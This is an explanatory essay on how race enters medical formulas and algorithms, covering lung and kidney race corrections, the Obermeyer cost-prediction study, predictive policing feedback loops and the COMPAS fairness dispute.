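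A spirometer compares each patient's breath with a predicted value for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and the correction changes only that predicted value. Suppose the value is 4 litres for a White man, and doctors treat anything below 80 percent of it as impaired. He counts as impaired below 3.2 litres. A 13 percent correction lowers the predicted value for a Black man of the same age and height to 3.48 litres, so he counts as impaired only below about 2.8 litres.

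That difference can determine whether a sick worker gets any money. Lundy Braun, a professor of medical science and Africana studies, told Brown University (2013) that she first learned of race correction from an asbestos lawsuit in Baltimore. The asbestos maker's lawyers wanted the court to require the correction before workers could qualify for compensation. She thought it mattered less in the clinic, because most doctors she interviewed relied mainly on an examination and the patient's history. In South Africa, where the same issue came up in a major asbestos case, some doctors switched the correction off.

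Braun and two colleagues also reviewed 226 papers that made up the evidence for the correction. Fewer than one in five defined race, and only 6 percent looked at socioeconomic factors. The papers found that almost every other group in the world had smaller lungs than White people, and most of the papers that found this attributed it to innate differences or body build.

A real average gap in lung function does not by itself justify the correction. If half the miners in a town have dust disease, a doctor who compares each miner with the average miner will tell many sick men that their lungs are normal. Race correction makes the same mistake to the extent that pollution, poverty or dangerous work has damaged Black people's lungs. It would be more defensible if the gap came from harmless differences in build, such as a shorter trunk for the same height. But *Race-specific spirometry equations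 may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* cites several studies in which body proportions did not explain the gap.

### Who gains and who loses from race-neutral lung equations

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published separate equations for different racial groups in place of a fixed percentage. The predicted values for African Americans were still 10 to 15 percent lower than those for white people. *Reconsidering the Use of Race in Spirometry Interpretation*, an editorial in American Family Physician, gives the example of a 65-year-old man whose result is 70 percent of the predicted value if the operator enters "White" and 82 percent if the operator enters "Black". The lower result indicates moderate lung disease, and the higher one indicates normal lungs.

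One way to choose between such results is to check which better predicts what happens to patients. The same editorial describes an analysis of more than 3,000 people in which race correction did not improve predictions of serious lung illness. Low lung function is also associated with higher mortality regardless of race, which would be surprising if a low reading were simply normal for Black people. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart endorsed new equations that average across groups and do not use race.

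These equations make the average Black patient look sicker than before and the average White patient look healthier. Whether that is good for someone depends on what the result is for. Horsfall and colleagues collected estimates of the effects:

| Decision | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for lung impairment | Eligibility doubles | Eligibility falls by 25 percent |
| Place in the queue for a lung transplant | Wait shortens by 4.3 days | Wait lengthens by 1.1 days |
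| Jobs with a lung test, such as firefighting | More people disqualified | Fewer people disqualified |
| Surgery for lung cancer | Surgeons' referrals fall from 79 to 53 percent | No estimate |

The change in transplant waits is tiny, while the drop in surgery could lead to more deaths. But the surgery figures come from American surgeons' responses to hypothetical cases, and most of the other figures come from models, so nobody yet knows how closely real decisions will match them.

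Surgeons refuse to remove part of a lung when the patient seems to have too little lung function to spare. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites earlier research finding that race-adjusted equations don't predict complications after surgery any better than race-neutral ones. The fall in referrals is therefore not a strong argument for keeping the adjustment. Surgeons could instead revise their cutoffs, which they chose when the equations were different.

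Some specialists would record a patient's ethnic origin without adjusting the lung measurements for it. Hughes (2024), in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, recalls recommending in an earlier book that laboratories note it on the report "rather than correct the lung volumes by an arbitrary figure". That leaves the judgment to a doctor, who may know about the patient's asbestos exposure but may also have learned at medical school that Black people have smaller lungs. According to a New England Journal of Medicine podcast, most American hospitals still use race-corrected spirometers.

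### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. They can measure it directly by infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how fast it clears, but laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

A widely used formula from 1999 raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2 percent, and a successor from 2009 raised it by 15.9 percent, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. Researchers had found that Black Americans in their studies had more creatinine in their blood than White Americans whose kidneys filtered equally well. They supposed that Black people had more muscle. For a man with a high creatinine level, the 2009 formula was:

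estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 54-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the formula gives an estimate of 18 without the factor for race and 20.9 with it. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant only when the estimate falls to 20. With the same blood test, this man can therefore start building up time now if he is White but not if he is Black.

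He has to wait until his uncorrected estimate falls to about 17.3, since 17.3 times 1.159 is about 20. If his kidneys lose 1.5 units a year, the correction delays him by almost two years compared with a White man whose kidneys decline at the same pace. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, which followed Black people with chronic kidney disease, found a similar delay. Without the race factor, their estimates fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

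The delay is unfair only if the lower estimate is closer to the truth, and the evidence on that conflicts. An earlier study of the same patients found that dropping the factor made the estimates less accurate across the whole range of kidney function. The later researchers looked separately at patients with badly damaged kidneys, near the cutoff for a transplant, and found that the factor made the estimates too high. Both findings can be true, because one multiplier can't fit every stage of a disease, but the second is the relevant one for transplants.

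The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the debate among its members as a "duel over accuracy". Some thought dropping race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought a yes-or-no question about race that ignored ancestry and social circumstances lacked scientific merit. In 2021 the task force recommended a new formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex.

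Researchers refitted the whole formula to data from Black and non-Black patients together, rather than just deleting the 1.159, so everybody's results changed. The man in the example now gets 19.2 whatever his race. That is lower than the old result for a Black man but higher than the old result for a White man, so some White patients now have to wait slightly longer to qualify. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, found that it still had errors in both groups, underestimating true kidney function by a median of 3.6 units in Black people and overestimating it by 3.9 in others.

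A better remedy is a measurement that depends less on muscle. One candidate is cystatin C, a protein that most cells produce. Inker's group got its most accurate results by combining it with creatinine, but the cystatin C test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it. The test would also help patients whom the racial categories never fitted. The American formulas came from studies of African Americans, but doctors elsewhere applied them to Black people with different ancestry and diets. European researchers have since developed a formula using Black participants from France, Ivory Coast and Congo, according to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*.

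### Giving back lost waiting time

The American transplant network required the race-free formula for new candidates from July 2022. This did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. In December the network's board voted unanimously to backdate their waiting times, and the policy took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023). Hospitals had to search old medical records for the date when each Black candidate would have qualified without the race factor.

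Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effects using the records of 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 Black candidates received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney by June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates didn't change significantly, and White patients still had the highest rate.

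In a commentary on the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". This is plausible, partly because the total number of transplants was rising. But a kidney can go to only one person, and a small loss to other patients would be hard to detect. Black people make up about 30 percent of the list, so if every extra kidney they received would otherwise have gone to somebody else, the transplant rate for everyone else would have fallen by only about 2.3 per 1,000 listings. Even then, the policy would only have given Black patients back the places in the queue that they had lost under the old formula.

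Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra time, which surprised Khazanchi. Some had probably never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, so they had no old result to correct. Some hospitals may also have had more staff than others to search for records from distant clinics. Both explanations mean that the remedy worked best for patients who had received regular care. It also couldn't help people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, and changing a multiplier addresses only a small part of the cause.

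### The case for keeping race in some formulas

Most defenders of using race in medical formulas argue that it can carry information about things a doctor hasn't measured, such as pollution, diet or earlier neglect. They don't claim that race is biological. If these unmeasured factors make a disease more common in one group, a formula without race may underestimate that group's risk, and doctors may send too few of its members for tests.

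In 2023, Sara Khor and colleagues tried to predict whether colorectal cancer would return after treatment. They found that the formula without race was less accurate for minority patients and missed more of their recurrences, so doctors using it might have followed those patients less closely. Including race in the cancer formula could therefore bring minority patients more care, whereas in the kidney formula it brought Black patients less care by making them look healthier.

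Even an accurate formula can help to perpetuate unequal outcomes. A calculator obstetricians used to predict the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women lower odds than otherwise similar White women. Even if past births had followed that pattern, some of the difference could have come from how hospitals had treated those women. A doctor who used the calculator to advise against a vaginal birth would then help to keep the pattern going. The developers later removed race from the calculator.

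A 2024 evidence review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race from a formula depend on the clinical setting. A panel of 14 experts also warns in its guidance against removing race automatically. As Horsfall and colleagues explain, the panel treats a formula that helps a patient and doctor decide on a test differently from one that rations a scarce resource. The main danger in a decision about a prostate biopsy is a forecast that is less accurate for some groups, whereas in rationing kidneys even an accurate forecast may lead to an unfair waiting list.

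This position is reasonable, but it can make delay too easy. For decades, doctors adjusted spirometer readings for race based on studies that rarely defined it. Anyone who wants to keep race in a formula should have to show that it improves decisions for the patients it affects, and should look for a direct measurement to replace race.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Race can also affect an algorithm's results when it is not an input. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. These patients got more appointments and help from dedicated nurses, in the hope of preventing emergencies. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

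Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software closely, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. They also had medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3 percent. For those in the top 45 percent, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

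The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The developers deliberately excluded race. They also treated future cost as a measure of future need, which was standard in the industry. Sick people generally cost more, and one purpose of the programme was to save money.

The trouble is that a patient's bills depend on how much care the patient gets as well as on how ill the patient is. Consider two invented patients, each with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and kidney disease:

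| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
| Spending per illness | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Cost next year | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Above a cutoff of $10,000? | Yes | No |

The Black patient might miss appointments because the clinic is two bus rides away, or might have a doctor who orders fewer tests. Either would result in fewer insurance claims, from which the software correctly predicts a lower bill. The Black patient would need a fifth illness to reach the cutoff, so the software leaves out someone who is just as ill.

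Obermeyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Yet the cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups, so a company that checked its product only against actual costs would have found hardly any bias. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

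Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540 a year, because they were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. This suggests that some of them weren't getting care until a condition had become serious.

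### How many more Black patients would qualify

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared White patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

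This result, the study's most famous, came from a simulation that used illnesses patients turned out to have during the year. No program can know those in advance, so the result doesn't forecast what better software would do. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, still without using race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent in the model that predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

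The new illness model was worse at finding expensive patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those the cost model ranked highest. An insurer that wants to find its most expensive customers would prefer the cost model. Which model is better depends on what the programme is for, so a technical test of accuracy can't settle the question.

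Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked people at random from those with the same scores. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. This weakens the common reassurance that software only advises the people who make the decisions.

The researchers told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable".

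The study is unusually strong evidence for part of Ruha Benjamin's argument. It identifies the decision that caused the disparity, measures the effect, and shows that a different decision would have reduced it. The researchers didn't follow patients to find out whether any died or became sicker because the software overlooked them. They also accepted the hospital's assumption that the neediest patients would benefit most from the programme. If the extra nurses did little for people with many illnesses, selecting more of these patients would be fairer but might not improve anyone's health.

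### Benjamin's reply in Science

Science published the study with a commentary by Benjamin, "Assessing risk, automating racism", which praised it for finding the precise mechanism. Benjamin asks readers to imagine that such a tool had existed in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with what proved to be cancer. In reality, the hospital treated Lacks in a segregated ward, and she died. In the imagined version, the software predicts that her care will cost little because hospitals have always spent less on Black patients. Staff send her home, and she dies in much the same way, although nobody has considered her race. Benjamin argues that the records of segregated medicine become the data for software presented as neutral.

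The story makes the connection vivid but exaggerates what the real tool did. The software chose people for additional support, and a low score was not an instruction to discharge a patient with cancer. The 2019 study used data from the previous few years, not from the era of segregated wards, so the spending gap it found was recent, whatever its older causes.

Benjamin disagrees with the researchers mainly about their language. They wrote that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduces the use of care, and they listed patients' lack of trust as one possible reason. She objects that this wording hides who is responsible. In her view, it is more accurate to say that Black patients are "valued less" than that they "cost less", and the problem is the medical profession's lack of trustworthiness rather than patients' lack of trust. She makes a similar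 complaint about the name "Tuskegee study", which leaves out the US Public Health Service, the agency that ran the study.

She is right that the phrase is vague, but the data don't establish her explanation either. The $1,801 gap could come from doctors who take Black patients less seriously, or from distance, work schedules and the cost of getting to a clinic. The researchers cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care, so what happens during an appointment does affect the care patients receive. The trial doesn't show how much of the gap this effect explains, and prejudice and transport problems would need different remedies.

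Changing what the tool predicts addresses Benjamin's complaint that designers weren't thinking about racism when they chose the target. It does not change the spending gap, except for patients who get into the programme. Benjamin writes that if institutions valued Black people more, the original tool might have worked equally well for everyone. In the example of the invented patients, equal spending per illness would likewise have produced equal scores.

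The new target also depends partly on past treatment, because a chronic illness enters a patient's record only when a doctor diagnoses it. If a woman has diabetes but has never had a blood sugar test, software that counts diagnoses will treat her as healthy. If doctors overlook illness more often in Black patients, the corrected model will still rank some of them too low, and the 84 percent reduction will overstate how much of the problem the new target fixed.

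Benjamin wants people to build tools that examine how institutions produce risk, instead of only scoring individuals. The study contains a simple version of such a tool. Each year, a hospital could use existing technology to compare its spending on Black and White patients with the same illnesses, and publish the difference by department. The public could then use these figures to hold managers accountable. Correcting a score, by contrast, can make a hospital's selection of patients fair while leaving everyone else's care as unequal as it was.

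### Newer medical AI

Recent medical AI makes it harder to distinguish algorithms that use race from those that ignore it. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI models could predict patients' recorded race from medical images, such as X-rays, in which radiologists could see no sign of it. Deleting the race column from a dataset therefore doesn't ensure that a model ignores race when it makes a diagnosis, although the finding doesn't prove that models use it.

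In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested advanced models that read chest X-rays. The models labeled ill patients as healthy more often when the patients came from disadvantaged groups, and the error was even more common for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women. Like a low score in the 2019 study, a missed diagnosis means the patient doesn't get further care.

Chatbots read doctors' notes, which often mention race. The same year, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient's background. When the note described the patient as Black, homeless or gay, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the medical facts warranted. The danger for Black patients was therefore too much intervention rather than too little. No developer had written a multiplier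 like the kidney formula's 1.159, but the models had learned to treat the word "Black" as relevant. Companies have since replaced these models, so the size of the effect may be different today.

Choosing what an algorithm should predict also remains a problem. A 2026 review, *Toward equitable digital health*, traces bias in medical AI mainly to unrepresentative training data, inputs that stand in for race, and badly chosen objectives, and still uses healthcare cost as a leading example. Horsfall and colleagues add that commercial secrecy often prevents doctors and regulators from checking which of these is causing bias. Even with full access, they might not agree on how to check. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a study of software that predicts which patients will return to hospital, notes that there is no agreed method for routinely measuring bias in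 models already in use.

The test that Omar and colleagues used is cheap enough for any hospital to run before it buys a chatbot. Staff can submit the same notes with only the patient's race changed and compare the advice. But the cost-predicting software would have passed this test, because it had no field for race. Finding its fault required comparing its scores with how ill the patients were.

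## Police records and risk scores

Police records are harder to check than the hospital software's scores. They contain only the crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered, so they depend on where officers go and whether residents trust the police enough to call. American police have used software trained on such records to decide where to patrol, a practice called predictive policing. Courts use related software to estimate how likely police are to arrest a defendant again.

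### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Two hypothetical districts, Northside and Southside, have equal crime. Police have recorded 60 incidents in Northside and 40 in Southside, perhaps only because more officers worked in Northside last year. Each day, the one available patrol goes to the district with the higher count, where it discovers and records one incident. After 100 days, the records stand at 160 and 40. Each new record is accurate, but because the patrol never went to Southside, Northside's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 80 percent while the two districts still have equal crime.

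Calls from the public weaken this feedback loop. If residents of each district also reported one incident a day, the totals would be 260 and 140, and Northside's share would be 65 percent. How much calls weaken the loop depends on the type of crime. Burglary victims often call the police, but people who buy and sell drugs hardly ever do, so records of drug crime depend mostly on where officers look.

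Benjamin quotes a resident of the Los Angeles neighbourhood where she grew up, who explained the loop by saying that if police look only on Crenshaw and pull over only Black people, that is where they will find something. Benjamin would rename crime prediction algorithms "crime production algorithms".

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known predictive policing program came from PredPol, a California company. It borrowed a model from seismology, in which each crime, like an earthquake, makes further ones nearby more likely for a while. The program divides a city into small squares and forecasts a crime rate for each:

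forecast rate = μ + the sum, over earlier crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's ordinary rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. The company stressed that the program used only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. To estimate actual drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-White and poor areas, as elsewhere.

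The algorithm sent officers back to the areas that already appeared most often in the records. Lum and Isaac calculated that it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people, although the estimated rates of drug use were about equal. They then simulated feedback by adding 20 percent to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those places. They wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

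Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. She said the study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police, and that its argument applied to any model trained on uncorrected police records. Another objection was that people don't always take drugs at home, so an estimate based on addresses may put the crime in the wrong place. Lum answered that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors.

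The fact that some drug users travel could hardly explain a 200-fold difference. A better objection is that police can see a street sale more easily than a private party. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how visible the drug use was rather than a decision to police Black areas more heavily. The study can't separate these two explanations, but software trained on the records would repeat the pattern either way.

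### When the loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the problem mathematically, using an urn of balls as a model. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in one district and black balls for those in another. Each day, police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

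When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls depends only on the starting numbers and luck. If an urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the long-run share of red averages 60 percent, and about 95 percent of the time it settles between 50 and 70 percent. Sending patrols in proportion to the records, instead of always to the district with the higher count, doesn't necessarily make the imbalance worse. But the records never reveal that the districts have equal crime.

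In this model, a small real difference in crime between two districts produces a much larger difference in patrols. If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its share in proportion to crime would be about 52 percent. Each visit there adds slightly more recorded crimes on average, and the extra records lead to more visits.

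Ensign and colleagues also showed that reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. For example, if the model gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, their formula sends 53.6 percent of patrols to the district with the 11 percent rate, barely more than its fair share. This result assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. If they do, a program trained largely on victims' reports is much less vulnerable to the loop than the Oakland simulation might suggest.

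They proposed a correction for the crimes that officers discover themselves. If police spend 90 percent of their days in one of two districts, the program should ignore 90 percent of the incidents they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. In simulations, patrols were eventually divided roughly in proportion to the true crime rates. The correction does not account for whom officers stop within each district.

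Reports from victims can be uneven too. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá and found that models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, which could leave those districts with too little police attention.

Police departments that give up predictive software often use maps of recent crimes to decide where to send officers. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with these hot-spot maps over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight scenarios and the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. In some scenarios, the feedback loop sent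 more police to White neighbourhoods. The paper warns that PredPol's bias grew faster, so PredPol might do worse over a longer period. But hot-spot maps also create a feedback loop, so the loop alone is not a reason to prefer them.

### The Los Angeles experiment

These simulations assume that officers follow the forecasts and record what they find. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used evidence from real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a police analyst separately mapped 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, where they expected burglaries, car thefts or thefts from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

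The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested were similar on algorithm days and analyst days, with no statistically significant difference. Police made about twice as many arrests in the boxes picked by the algorithm as in those picked by the analyst, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5 percent) than in the analyst's (14.9 percent).

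This experiment deserves more weight than a simulation because it was randomised and involved real officers, but it tested only whether the algorithm led to more biased arrests than the analyst did. If both sent too many officers to Black and Latino streets, the comparison would find no difference. It was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because crimes that police recorded on algorithm days entered the division's files, which the analyst could use for the next map.

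Drawing on the writer Jackie Wang, Benjamin worries that officers will treat anyone inside a marked box as suspicious. The experiment can't test that either, because officers carried maps with boxes on both kinds of day. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. They also acknowledge that the result might not hold for drug offences or other crimes where officers have more discretion. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders.

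### What became of PredPol

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief gave the financial effects of the pandemic as the reason, not activists' concerns. In 2021, the company behind the software renamed itself Geolitica. That year, The Markup (2021) and Gizmodo analysed predictions that the company had left on an unprotected server, and found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across 38 cities. The analysis confirmed that actual forecasts followed the pattern in the Oakland simulation, but it couldn't show how far they departed from the true distribution of crime.

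The forecasts were also inaccurate. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent.

That number is weaker evidence against the program than it seems. The program made about 80 predictions a day in a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so even a perfect forecaster would have been wrong most of the time. A fairer test would compare its boxes with boxes that an officer chose, as the Los Angeles experiment did. Plainfield's police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, and none of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that resulted directly from one. If officers ignored the predictions, the program wasted money but couldn't have started a feedback loop.

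Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. It said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had acquired another predictive policing product, HunchLab, in 2018.

### COMPAS and ProPublica's investigation

Police and courts have also tried to predict what individuals will do. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence, to warn him against committing crimes. A computer analysis had put him on a "heat list" of about 400 people. The RAND Corporation later evaluated the list and found that people on it were no less likely than similar people to be shot, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

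The most famous individual risk score is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed for American courts and prisons. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on their criminal history and answers to a questionnaire. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race.

The news organisation ProPublica investigated the score in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The reporters matched the scores to court and jail records to check whether each person went back to jail for a new offence within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would.

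| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51 percent) | 966 (39 percent) |
| No new arrest, but a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45 percent) | 349 of 1,488 (23 percent) |
| New arrest, but a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28 percent) | 461 of 966 (48 percent) |
| Medium or high score, and a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63 percent) | 505 of 854 (59 percent) |

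ProPublica emphasised the third row, the false positive rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the last row was the right test. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so a judge could interpret it the same way for any defendant.

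A mistake in ProPublica's data doesn't settle the dispute. ProPublica kept some reoffenders it should have left out because their two-year follow-up periods hadn't ended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but had little effect on the false positive rates. Some critics objected to counting a medium score as a prediction of reoffending, but the racial difference in false positives persists at higher cutoffs.

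### Why both sides can be right

The two tests conflict for a mathematical reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that any score with a cutoff must obey:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate, as in the loan example, but with a new arrest in place of a missed payment.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people with a new arrest.
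- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the score fails to flag.

Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have a new arrest, and the score flags 325 of them. Because 60 percent of its flags are correct, it must also flag about 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 43 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so the score flags 260 of the 400 people with a new arrest and about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 29 percent. PPV, which Northpointe used, is the same in both groups, but the false positive rate, which ProPublica used, is higher in the first.

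A developer could lower the first group's rate to 29 percent while keeping 60 percent of the flags correct. But the score would then miss 57 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent.

In ProPublica's data, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two false positive rates, depending on which group's other figures are held fixed. Because that part of the gap follows from arithmetic, a company that kept its flags equally reliable for both groups couldn't remove it just by changing the software.

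Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same risk in both groups, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. This applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's, because the result doesn't depend on who or what assigns the scores.

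Which measure matters more depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova showed that if a high score leads to a harsher penalty, unequal error rates mean that harmless people in one group receive harsher penalties on average than harmless people in the other. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive may benefit the person flagged.

False positive rates can also mislead. The researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel point out that police could lower a group's rate by arresting more harmless people. In the example above, suppose police arrest another 500 people from the first group for trivial offences, and all of them get low scores and stay out of trouble. The false positive rate falls from 43 to 22 percent, although the original defendants' scores are unchanged and 500 more people have an arrest record.

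### Is matching the recorded crime rate still unjust?

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged the risk scores by whether people were arrested again. Benjamin objects to this test. She writes that if a prediction matches the current crime rate, "it is still unjust", because selective policing and punishment helped to produce the rate. She suggests judging predictions by each group's share of the population instead.

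Benjamin's objection to the records can be right even when a score passes every test in the COMPAS dispute. Suppose half the Black defendants and half the White defendants in a county commit another crime, and police catch 80 percent of the Black offenders but 60 percent of the White ones. The recorded reoffending rates will be 40 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for White defendants. A score that matched these rates would make Black defendants look more dangerous, though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking the score against more arrest records wouldn't reveal the mistake.

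The Oakland evidence suggests a distortion of this kind for drug offences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examined it in risk scores by adding estimates of unrecorded crimes to arrest records. The gap between Black and White people's scores was larger among people with similar estimated offending than among people with similar arrest records.

Other crimes don't necessarily follow the same pattern. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) studied violent crimes in 16 states and found that which racial group was more likely to be arrested, and by how much, depended on the type of crime. The Markup also cites a 2012 government report which found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than White and richer victims. This could make crime in their neighbourhoods look relatively more common than it is, without any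 decision by the police.

Population share is a poor substitute for the crime rate, at least for serious violence. Black Americans are about one in seven US residents but about half of the country's murder victims. Selective policing can't explain most of that difference, because police learn of most killings when someone finds a body, not because a patrol was nearby. A city that assigned homicide detectives by population would give too few to the families who lose the most relatives. Chouldechova likewise considers it difficult to justify giving each group the same share of high-risk ratings when predicting reoffending.

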